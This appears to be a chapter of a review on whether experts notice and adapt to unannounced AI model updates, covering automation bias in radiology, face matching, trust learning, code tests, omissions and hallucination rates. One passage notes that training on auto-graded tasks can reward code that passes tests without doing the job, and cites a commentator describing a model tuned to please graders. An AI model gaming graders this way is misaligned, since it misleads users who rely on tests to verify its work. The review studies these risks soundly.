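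### Checking as a routine

If experts checked AI answers out of habit, regardless of how much they trusted the AI, a better model wouldn't lead them to stop. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that checking can be such a habit. In a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, while only 37% agreed that they generally trust chatbots' answers. People who trusted chatbots more didn't report checking less (the correlation was 0.01).

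The survey gives a reason not to treat trust as a measure of checking, but it is weak evidence about professionals. About 70% of the participants were students, and participants reported their own habits, which people may make sound better than they are. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, so it could have missed a weak link between them. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, which is in the expected direction but still too small to be clear.

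The survey also compares different people at one point in time. Even if trusting users check as often as sceptical ones, both may check less after a year without finding an error. To learn whether an update changes how often users check, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after it.

Even when a routine makes an expert look, she may not notice a problem. Breast-screening readers examine every mammogram because that is their job, but when they used the AI, the British readers still missed cancers they had found without it. Permission requests are also a routine, because the software waits for an answer, yet most testers approved the dangerous command. A programmer's automatic tests are more dependable because a failed test is reported however tired or trusting she is, although she still has to act on it.

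### What expertise protects against

Several studies compared professionals with different amounts of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the researchers had made up and presented as an AI's. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table also shows how Kim and colleagues' readers judged the harmless spots in the brain scans.

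| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless spots rated clear, no AI | Harmless spots rated clear, AI marked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

In both studies, experience helped when the AI was wrong. The AI's marks didn't mislead the very experienced readers of brain scans, who rated as many harmless spots as clear with the marks as without them. They also worked faster with the AI, taking about 118 seconds per scan instead of 154. But this group had only three readers. They could also check each mark just by looking at that spot, and they knew what a harmless loop in a blood vessel looks like.

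The mammogram results are less reassuring, because even very experienced radiologists gave the right grade to fewer than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from differences between the mammograms, since the right and wrong suggestions appeared on different ones. A grade is also harder to check than a mark on a scan, because the radiologist has to judge the whole image again and neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart.

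This experiment is unusually relevant to updates because the radiologists formed their first impression from suggestions that were all correct, and the errors began only afterward. Ten cases are too few to develop the habits of someone who has used a system for years. But after this short run of good advice, even the most experienced readers weren't wary enough to resist the errors that followed.

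Most other comparisons also found that wrong AI advice misled experienced readers less. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one grade, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Readers followed the altered advice in 36% of the cases designed to test this, and the least experienced were the most susceptible. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that misleading output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases, but did not noticeably change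 the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

Pathologists with more experience also relied less on the AI, by about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 for each step up in experience (for example, from 5–10 years to 10–15). But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* found no significant difference in errors between readers with more and less experience of mammography, or between those with more and less experience of AI tools. Familiarity with the tool may therefore protect people less than knowledge of the task, though no study here compares the two directly.

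General professional training offers little protection when it doesn't apply to the case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited people online who said they were doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another. Each doctor saw 60 patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give them a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After every decision, the doctor immediately learned, without extra effort, whether the patient had recovered.

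| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 70 | 68 |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "less sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 51 | 47 |
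| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, and roughly seven of those 13 failed to recover as a result. In the second, the drug did nothing, but the doctors still thought it worked, especially for the patients the AI had recommended it for. If they had seen the error and followed the AI only out of caution, they would have rated the drug equally for both groups. Doctors in the first experiment also reported how reliable the AI seemed and how they felt about AI in general, but neither answer predicted whom they treated.

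The AI's labels were hard to check, even though doctors saw outcomes immediately and without effort. No single outcome could prove a label wrong, since a "less sensitive" patient might recover anyway. To check the labels, a doctor had to track recovery rates with and without the drug over dozens of patients, and her own choices left some of these groups very small. In the first experiment, doctors typically left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The disease was also invented, so the participants were professionals without expertise in the task. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing else about the patients. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether experts make quick checks, but they do show that fast feedback can't replace such a check.

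Doctors also miss errors in text about real medicine. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in AI-written medical information. They did no better when the stakes were higher, whereas a larger reward reduced over-reliance in the maze studies. The clinicians may not have taken the simulated stakes seriously, or they may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors, in which case trying harder wouldn't have helped.

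In a trial that Ashoo also describes, physicians had completed 20 hours of training about AI and could consult standard medical resources. Those who received error-prone AI advice were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the control group. The training and resources didn't prevent the harm, although they may have reduced it. Looking up a citation is quick, but deciding whether the evidence supports a treatment for a particular patient can take as long as working out the answer without the AI.

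Expertise therefore seems to protect people from AI errors best when the AI points to something specific that they can examine and recognise as harmless. It protects them less when they have to grade a whole image, and perhaps least when the AI overlooks something and so gives them nothing to examine. Many of the brain-scan readers assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they weren't much concerned about aneurysms it might overlook. An update that replaces false alarms with an equal number of missed cases could make these readers more likely to err, even if the software's accuracy and their own skill stayed the same.

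## Do users notice an update and adjust to it?

An expert who checks an AI's recommendations also collects evidence about the AI, so she might notice an unannounced update. But she might not know how to adjust to it, because she could judge the new version's overall accuracy correctly without knowing which kinds of case it now gets wrong. She could also change how she works because the recommendations look different, without realising that the model has changed.

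### Matching faces in Civil War photographs

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, came closest to testing a real model update with recommendations that users can quickly check. They studied the kind of search people make on Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying soldiers in old portraits. A user submits a portrait, and a face-recognition model lists similar faces from the site's database, most similar first. The user can open any of these beside the original and judge whether the two show the same person.

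The researchers built a copy of the search page and recruited 252 people online, who each made eight searches (2,016 in total). Each search used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, and participants weren't told which. They searched for seven different portraits, one of them twice, once with each model. Participants had to compare at least three results side by side. They then rated the model's accuracy and, from the second search on, said whether it was the same model as in the previous search.

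On the 20 portraits in the study, the new model had an average precision of 0.79, compared with 0.41 for the old one. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when correct matches appear near the top of the list. The new model also returned fewer results, with an average of 20 per portrait compared with 378 for the old model.

Even so, participants were right about whether the model had changed only 48.87% of the time. They said it had changed after 57% of the real changes, but also after 62% of the searches in which it had stayed the same. Mohanty and colleagues take this to mean that people were better at recognising when the model had changed than when it hadn't. A simpler explanation is that people tended to answer "changed" either way, so their answers were almost no help in telling whether it had.

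The page showed how many results each search returned, which was a useful clue to the model behind it. The old model returned more than 100 results for 12 of the 20 portraits, and the new model did so for only one. By a rough calculation, someone who attributed every list of more than 100 results to the old model would have been right about 64% of the time. But participants didn't know that the models differed in this way, and the number of results had no clear effect on their answers. Waiting time had no clear effect either, although the researchers had made one model much slower than the other for some participants.

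According to Mohanty and colleagues, participants relied mainly on how accurate each model had seemed. Apparent accuracy is a poor guide when nearly every search involves a different portrait, because a difficult portrait can make a good model look bad. Some participants thought a single model was adapting when the software had switched models, and others thought the model had changed when it had not. Professionals have the same difficulty at work, since they rarely give the same case to both versions.

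Participants' ratings did reflect the better results. On average, they rated the new model's accuracy at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one, although they couldn't tell when they were using the new model.

### Benefits that nobody noticed

The new model's effect on people's own results looks small at first.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches in the results that people found | 56.05% | 62.64% |
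| Matches chosen by people that were correct | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted when the results held no correct match | 25.4% | 27.5% |

Only the change in the first row was statistically clear, and Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal. But that row covers only the correct matches that the model had listed. The old model retrieved 54% of the correct matches for the average portrait, and the new one 76%. Multiplying these figures by people's success in finding the listed matches gives a rough estimate that people found 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. They therefore gained a good deal from the update, although they couldn't detect it.

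Comparing two faces takes only seconds, but people often get it wrong, and they were no better at it with the new model. With either model, about one in five of the matches they chose was wrong. When the list held no correct match, they rejected about 75% of the wrong suggestions with the old model and about 73% with the new one.

People averaged about five comparisons per search with the old model. With the new one, they made about one fewer and finished 17 seconds sooner. The new model's lists were much shorter and usually had the correct match at the top, so people had less to check, and the drop is not necessarily a sign of complacency. They also spent slightly longer on each comparison. Merely believing that the model had changed made little difference to how many comparisons people made or how long they took. They seem to have responded to the results they saw rather than to their beliefs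 about which model produced them.

The experiment can't show what happens when an update introduces new errors, because the new model did at least as well as the old one on each of the 20 portraits. The participants weren't experts in historical photographs, and eight searches gave them little time to form habits. The software also switched back and forth between the models, whereas a developer usually replaces the old version permanently. Because participants had to make three comparisons in every search, they couldn't stop checking altogether.

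### Experienced users who could switch between models

Mohanty and colleagues then asked 10 active users of the website to compare the same two models. These users knew the old model from their own research. The site announced the new model and let them switch between the two, but didn't explain how the models differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated 10 photographs and kept a diary.

The users preferred the new model for 54 of the 100 photographs, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Several liked the new model's shorter lists. One said that people give up looking for close matches after about 50 results, which suggests that shorter lists could lead users to check a larger share of the suggestions. Another enjoyed the old model's long lists because a match might turn up far down the page.

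The users disagreed about how the models worked. Some thought the old model gave special weight to hats, and one suspected that the new model could read writing on the photographs. Two felt the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Years of experience with Civil War portraits helped the users judge a match by the uniform or location as well as the face, but didn't give them a shared or reliable idea of what had changed in the software.

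One user discovered that the new model didn't return a matching face that the old model had ranked second. The user could see this only because both lists were available. After an ordinary update, the old list would have disappeared, and comparing the remaining suggestions with the portrait wouldn't have revealed that a better one was missing. Another user tested the new model on photographs already known to show the same person. This is a better test than relying on general impressions, because the user knows the right answer before searching.

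The diaries are evidence of what experienced users believe about an update, but not of how they behave. The researchers didn't record how often the 10 users switched models or compared faces, so the diaries can't show whether anyone checked more carefully with the new model.

### When only the explanations change

People may notice an update more easily if someone announces it and the AI explains its recommendations. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested this on online workers who judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each worker judged 15 cases with an AI's help, heard that the model was being updated, and then judged 15 more.

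The AI explained each recommendation by highlighting the two features that had influenced it most. After the update, some workers saw explanations that followed the old pattern, while others saw one or both features change. All workers on the same task received identical recommendations, so any difference between the groups had to come from the explanations. The workers never learned whether the recommendations were right.

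Before the update, the same three patterns came up repeatedly. For example, the AI always called a mushroom with a smooth cap and closely spaced gills "poisonous". Only 330 of the 1,167 workers in the analysis (28%) correctly answered all three questions about these patterns afterwards. Fifteen cases were too few for most workers to learn even these very simple patterns.

Users who had learned the old patterns were the most likely to notice that the explanations had changed. This is mildly reassuring, because they also have the most to lose when a model changes. But changes in an AI's reasons are easier to notice than changes in its mistakes, because the reasons appear with every recommendation.

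The workers' stated trust changed in the loan task, where most people have some idea of what matters. It tended to rise when the explanations switched from irrelevant details, such as the month of the loan, to the borrower's income and credit score, and to fall when they switched the other way. In the mushroom task, where most people had no basis for judging the explanations, trust didn't clearly change.

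The groups of workers didn't clearly differ in how often they followed the AI's advice in either task. This may have been reasonable, because every group got the same recommendations and had no evidence that the AI's accuracy had changed. Still, it means that users could report less trust in a survey after an update while continuing to accept the same advice.

Among the workers who had learned the patterns, those who saw a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the AI had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to be improvements. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system even after an update had made it worse. An expert who expects an update to be an improvement may mistake a new error in the AI's recommendations for progress.

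### How people learn about reliability from experience

Seeing whether each recommendation was right gives users better evidence than explanations or announcements do. Two experiments in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), and a third by the same team, tracked how people learn from this evidence case by case. Students classified ships on a map, saw an automated recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be correct.

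The automation's reliability shifted without warning. In some conditions, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In others, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. The students' estimates of reliability moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true value and never fully caught up. The most recent recommendation also strongly influenced their estimates. Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low reliability lowered later estimates too.

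Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, used the data from 240 of these students to compare several models of how people learn. One of the simplest is the delta rule, in which a person corrects her estimate by a fixed share of her latest surprise:

*new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)*

The outcome is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 90% of the time, and it then makes a mistake. With a learning rate of 0.03, her new estimate is 0.90 + 0.03 × (0 − 0.90), or about 87%. With a learning rate of 0.35, it is about 59%. A low rate keeps her from overreacting to bad luck but makes her slow to recognise a real change. A high rate has the opposite effect.

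The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions combines a slow estimate with a fast one. The person normally answers with the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed. The table shows how this works for a user who starts at 90%. It uses learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a switching point of 30 percentage points, the averages for students whose automation alternated between 95% and 55%, starting at 95%.

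| Latest recommendation | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Wrong | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| Wrong | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Right | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

One mistake barely changes the user's answer, a second more than halves it, and one correct recommendation then almost restores it. In this model, people can therefore overreact to recent cases and still be slow to recognise a lasting change. At a rate of 0.03, the slow estimate needs 23 cases to move halfway to a new level of reliability and 76 to move nine-tenths of the way. If reliability dropped from 95% to 55%, the slow estimate would still average about 67% after 40 cases.

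Some students were better described by a model in which a person keeps her estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then revises it in one step. Others showed no sign of learning. When reliability fell only from 90% to 70% before recovering, these non-learners made up 47% of the students whose answers clearly favoured one model. Many updates change overall accuracy by less than 20 percentage points, so a user could easily miss one even if she saw the result of every case.

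A similar pattern appears when people use AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people from the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). After learning whether the AI had been right, people did not change their estimate of its future accuracy in 67.3% of cases.

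On average, people seemed to adjust their estimates about half as much as they would have under a standard statistical rule for learning from evidence. But when Biswas and colleagues looked only at estimates that had changed, the adjustment was about 95% as large as it would have been under the rule. The overall average was lower because most estimates didn't change. People who left an estimate unchanged may still have learned something, but rounded their answer or not bothered to move the slider for a small change.

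People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected. A user who thinks an AI is right 95% of the time will be much more surprised by a mistake than by a correct recommendation, so an update that removes errors gives her little reason to revise her opinion. New errors should attract more attention, as long as she finds out about them.

### Behaviour can change while trust stays the same

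Users may also adjust what they do without changing their opinion of the AI. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people to judge whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was only 51 to 49. Participants gave an answer, saw an automated recommendation, and could then change their answer, but they were never told the correct one. Over 300 pictures, the automation's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

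Among the 80 people in the analysis, average trust stayed about the same in both groups. But as the experiment went on, people whose automation was improving switched to its answer more often when it disagreed with their own, while the others switched less often. Reliability changed by 50 percentage points, but the trends imply that the switching rate changed by only about 10 to 15 points. The difference between the two groups' trends was statistically clear, although neither trend was clear on its own.

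People could have produced this pattern without noticing any change in reliability. Automation that is always right disagrees with a person only when she is wrong, and she may often have been unsure of those answers. If it is right half the time, it also disagrees with her on pictures she judged correctly and perhaps confidently. If she deferred only when unsure, she would therefore follow more reliable automation more often, even if her opinion of it never changed. This would fit the Civil War study, in which people responded to the quality of the results but couldn't say when the model had changed.

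In Holland and Neyedli's *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), 80 people did the same kind of task and saw the correct answer after every picture. Even with this feedback, trust didn't rise or fall with the automation's reliability, but people who started with the reliable automation trusted it more throughout. People's accuracy followed the automation's reliability in both groups, and more strongly in the group whose automation got worse. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people in that group formed a good opinion of the automation early and then relied on it too much, but they didn't measure reliance directly.

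Opinions and reliance can change separately in other settings too. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label, but the label did not change their reliance or accuracy. It also cites research in which reliance rose in complex and uncertain situations while trust stayed the same.

### First impressions and expertise

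Experts can recognise mistakes that novices miss, so they should be better at noticing that an AI has changed. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* with photographs of insects and spiders. About half of the 111 people in their analysis had studied entomology for at least a year at university, while the others knew little about it. Everyone judged the same 40 labels from a simulated AI, of which 19 were right and 21 were wrong, but some people saw all the right ones first and others saw all the wrong ones first.

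The novices trusted the AI whichever order they saw, probably because they couldn't recognise most of its mistakes. The experienced people's trust started high and then fell when the correct labels came first, and 21 of 28 described this change themselves. When the wrong labels came first, their trust started low and stayed low. Although the AI had stopped making mistakes, only 8 of 27 said their trust had risen a little, while 11 said they had never trusted it and 5 said their trust had fallen. One person noticed the improvement but still distrusted the AI because its early mistakes had been so bad.

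This distrust wasn't unreasonable, because after 21 wrong labels followed by 19 right ones, the AI had still been wrong more often than right. But that overall record would have been a poor guide to the next label if the AI had permanently improved. An expert who has given up on an unreliable tool may therefore keep ignoring it after an update makes it useful. She won't accept many new errors, but she will also gain little from the better recommendations.

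The results are more encouraging for experts whose tool starts out good and gets worse. The experienced participants who saw correct labels first lowered their trust when the labels became wrong, but the change was extreme, from no mistakes to nothing but mistakes. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, reliability fell by 10 percentage points at a time, and people without special expertise didn't lower their trust even though they saw the correct answer every time. Most updates are probably closer to these smaller changes.

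Nourani and colleagues also required participants to say how confident they were in every label, so the experienced participants had to examine the 20th label as well as the first. A busy professional might have stopped checking after a long run of correct labels. The experiment therefore shows what people with relevant knowledge conclude when they examine an AI's answers, but not whether they would choose to examine them. The researchers also measured trust, but not whether people would have acted on the labels.

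### Overall accuracy and the location of errors

Most of these experiments asked people to judge a system as a whole, which isn't enough to protect the doctor in the readmission example. If an update moved errors from younger patients to elderly ones and left the total unchanged, even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy would not reveal the change. If the update also removed some errors, her estimate would rise, and she might accept more predictions for elderly patients even though those had become less reliable.

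To learn where the new errors are, she would need a separate estimate for elderly patients. This takes longer because she can update that estimate only when she sees an elderly patient. At a learning rate of 0.03, her estimate would move halfway to the new error rate after 23 elderly patients. If one patient in five is elderly, that would take about 115 patients in total.

But separate estimates also make some changes much easier to detect. Suppose the AI had never been wrong about elderly patients and is now wrong about one in ten of them. If the doctor had a reliable way to check its predictions, 22 checks on elderly patients would give her a 90% chance of finding at least one error. A change in overall accuracy is much harder to detect. She would need records of more than 400 cases with each version to have an 80% chance of telling 90% accuracy from 95% with the usual statistical test.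 Even attentive users who keep careful records could therefore miss such an improvement for months.

She would also have to recognise that an error in a group that has never produced one may be the first sign that the error pattern has changed. If her estimate for elderly patients had been 100%, the two-speed learning model in the table above predicts that it would drop to 65% after one mistake and return to 97% after the next correct prediction, so she would be alarmed for one case and then carry on much as before. The error deserves a longer response, such as checking the next 20 similar cases.

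People can learn an AI's new error pattern under favourable conditions. Workers in the 2019 update experiment did so, but the new errors followed a simple rule and the workers saw every result immediately. The students who classified ships were also given the right answer each time, whether or not they had examined the recommendation.

Experts often have to check a recommendation to get this information. If the doctor has stopped checking predictions for elderly patients, she gets little or no new evidence about their accuracy, so her estimate stays where it was before the update. She therefore learns least about the cases where new errors would do the most harm. An expert who checks every recommendation learns something about where the new model fails from each error she catches.

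However, an expert can learn only from the errors her check catches. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and she checks every recommendation and catches 90% of the errors. In every 1,000 recommendations, she finds about 45 errors and misses about 5. If an update leaves the error rate the same but her check catches only half of the new errors, she finds about 25 and misses about 25. From her own experience, she would reasonably conclude that the AI had improved, even though she was missing more errors than before.

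## Does the usual check catch a new kind of error?

An expert who checks every recommendation can still be worse off after an update if the new model makes a kind of mistake that her check doesn't catch. Her check may miss a new type of error, but it will usually catch a familiar type that appears in a new place.

Suppose a clerk uses an AI to copy figures from invoices and checks each copied figure against the original. The old version sometimes misread handwritten amounts. If an updated version misreads printed amounts instead, the same check catches those errors. But if the updated version leaves out a line of the invoice, every figure in the copy still matches the original, so she doesn't notice the omission.

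Omissions are only one way in which the type of error can change. A model that used to fail visibly, for example with a program that crashed, may start to produce plausible work that is wrong. A model that used to admit it didn't know something may start to guess. Most checks work better on some types of error than on others, so the overall catch rate depends on the mix:

*overall catch rate = sum over all types of (share of errors of that type × catch rate for that type)*

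### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A programmer asks an AI for the code and runs two tests to check that a $20 order includes a delivery charge and an $80 order does not. The old model sometimes misspells a variable name, so the program crashes and the tests fail. If an updated model makes the same mistake in the code for refunds, her tests will still expose it, as long as one of them runs that code.

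Suppose the updated model writes a program that gives free delivery only on orders *above* $50. Both tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly $50 has to pay for delivery. A test compares the program's result for one input with the answer the programmer expects, so passing it is little evidence that the program handles other inputs correctly. A third test, with an order of exactly $50, would expose the mistake, but she has to think of it, and the old model's crashes gave her no reason to. She could ask the AI to write more tests, but if it has misread the rule, its tests may repeat the mistake.

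The table uses illustrative numbers to show two updates that each halve the number of mistakes in 1,000 pieces of code. The programmer runs her tests on every piece.

| Model | Wrong code that fails the tests | Wrong code that passes | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Update that only removes visible failures | 40 | 10 | 80% | 10 |
| Update that also adds plausible mistakes | 20 | 30 | 40% | 30 |

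Her catch rate falls after both updates, but only the second one harms her. The first leaves the same 10 hidden mistakes as before and saves her from repairing 50 others. So a lower catch rate is bad only if the update increases the number of errors that her check can't expose.

There is some reason to expect updates of the second kind, because developers often train models on tasks that a program can grade. This training discourages the mistakes that the grader detects but not others, and it can reward code that passes the tests without doing the job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, a user whose checks resemble the grader's would be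 unlikely to notice the problem.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Mathematicians have a much stronger check. They can write a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows from the rules. Unless the program has a bug, it rejects any wrong step, however plausible it looks and wherever it occurs. An update that changes which steps an AI gets wrong therefore can't lead a mathematician to accept an invalid proof.

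But the program can't check whether the statement is the one she had in mind. Suppose she wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the AI's formal definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The statement is then trivial, because every such even number is 1 plus another odd number. The AI can prove this in a few lines, and the program will correctly accept the proof.

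To catch this mistake, she has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so the remaining check can still be quick, but she has to understand the mathematics. The programmer has a similar problem when she decides what her tests should expect, and her tests also cover only a few of the possible inputs. Most recommendations in medicine or law have no formal statement for a program to check.

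### Omissions

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people check answers from an AI that looks up facts about food, chemicals and diseases. The AI retrieves facts from a database built from more than 155,000 scientific papers, and the software displays those facts so that users can compare them with the AI's answer. Six people with experience in food science tried the system. They traced doubtful claims back to the evidence and sometimes recognised from their own knowledge that the database was incomplete.

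However, Lee and colleagues conclude that users can't verify information that is missing from both the retrieved facts and their own knowledge. In their example of how easy a gap is to overlook, the system was asked why spinach is good for gout and recognised "gout" but not "spinach" as something to look up. The only sign of this was that a table of recognised terms had no row for spinach. Six participants are too few to estimate how often users catch such gaps, but comparing an answer with the evidence on the screen can't reveal missing evidence.

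An omission can therefore make a quick check slow. An expert may need only one source to confirm that a claim is true, but she may have to repeat the whole search to confirm that nothing important is missing, as an airport screener might when checking an all-clear.

At least one recent update has made omissions more common. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher on a broad index of ability than the model it replaced, GPT-6.1 Sol. But the new model scored 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, one of the testing company's coding tests, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who checked only the facts in its answers would not have noticed the decline.

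A second check can help if it covers different errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also describes the company's other tests, including one of legal work in which judges grade each document against a list of criteria. The list can expose missing content, but not necessarily an invented fact. The current version of the test therefore also compares each document with its sources, and a document with a serious invention gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

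*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the reverse arrangement, in which an AI looks for mistakes in payments under the main US food-aid programme. The AI could not detect some types of error. When it flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target, and when it flagged all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary human review raised the number to 25, even at the 60% rate. In this simulation, adding human review helped more than having the AI flag every error it could detect, because reviewers could find errors in cases the AI hadn't flagged.

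### Guesses in place of refusals

When a model replies that it doesn't know, the user needs no check to see that she has to find the answer elsewhere. A wrong guess looks like any other answer, so she discovers it only if she checks. Models differ greatly in how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields that include law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

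*hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)*

According to Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate in late 2026 ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The rate doesn't show how many of a model's answers are wrong, because that also depends on how many questions the model gets right. The table combines the hallucination rates with accuracy figures from three of the company's 2026 articles: one on GPT-6 Astra, *Gemini 4 Argon*, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The shares of wrong and missing answers are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

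| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 5% | 37% |

The move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra made checking easier. GPT-6 Astra got slightly more questions right and gave about half as many wrong answers, mostly because it guessed less often. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, partly reversed this. Its hallucination rate on version 1.1 of the test was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

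A user who switched from Argon to Carbon would get a more accurate model that also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. For every 1,000 questions, Carbon gave about 100 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. If she checked nothing, she would still benefit from the switch as long as the harm from a wrong answer was less than about four times the benefit of a right one. If she looked up every answer, she would catch most of the extra mistakes, because a wrong fact is no harder to look up when it comes from a guess. The danger is greatest for a user who has learned that Argon rarely answers unless it is right, and has therefore stopped checking.

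These percentages don't transfer directly to other work. Argon's rate was 15% on the original test and 4% on version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy for current models. The rate also depends on the user's settings, since Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. The test measures models without users, so it shows that the type of error can differ between models, but not how experts respond to the difference.

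### Surprising errors on easy tasks

Users might adapt their checks if the new mistakes they notice make them more careful. This may be especially likely when an AI fails at something easy, because that would surprise people. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on the AI more than failures on hard tasks do.

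The 577 participants, all US adults recruited online, first watched an AI tool try to draw 10 diagrams from written instructions. Simple diagrams had three boxes in a row, while complex ones had up to seven boxes and a fork. Participants predicted whether each attempt would succeed and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

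Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Participants therefore had reason to bid what the attempt was worth to them, because their bid determined only whether they bought it, not how much they paid.

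| Failures seen in 10 attempts | Average bid | Value of an attempt if the tool kept failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more failures, but it made no clear difference whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, partly because earlier studies had found that people judge an AI to be less accurate when it fails at something easy.

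Bids also responded weakly to the number of failures. The value of an attempt in the last column fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected a different success rate from the one they saw. Still, the weak response fits the evidence that people revise their opinion of an AI too little.

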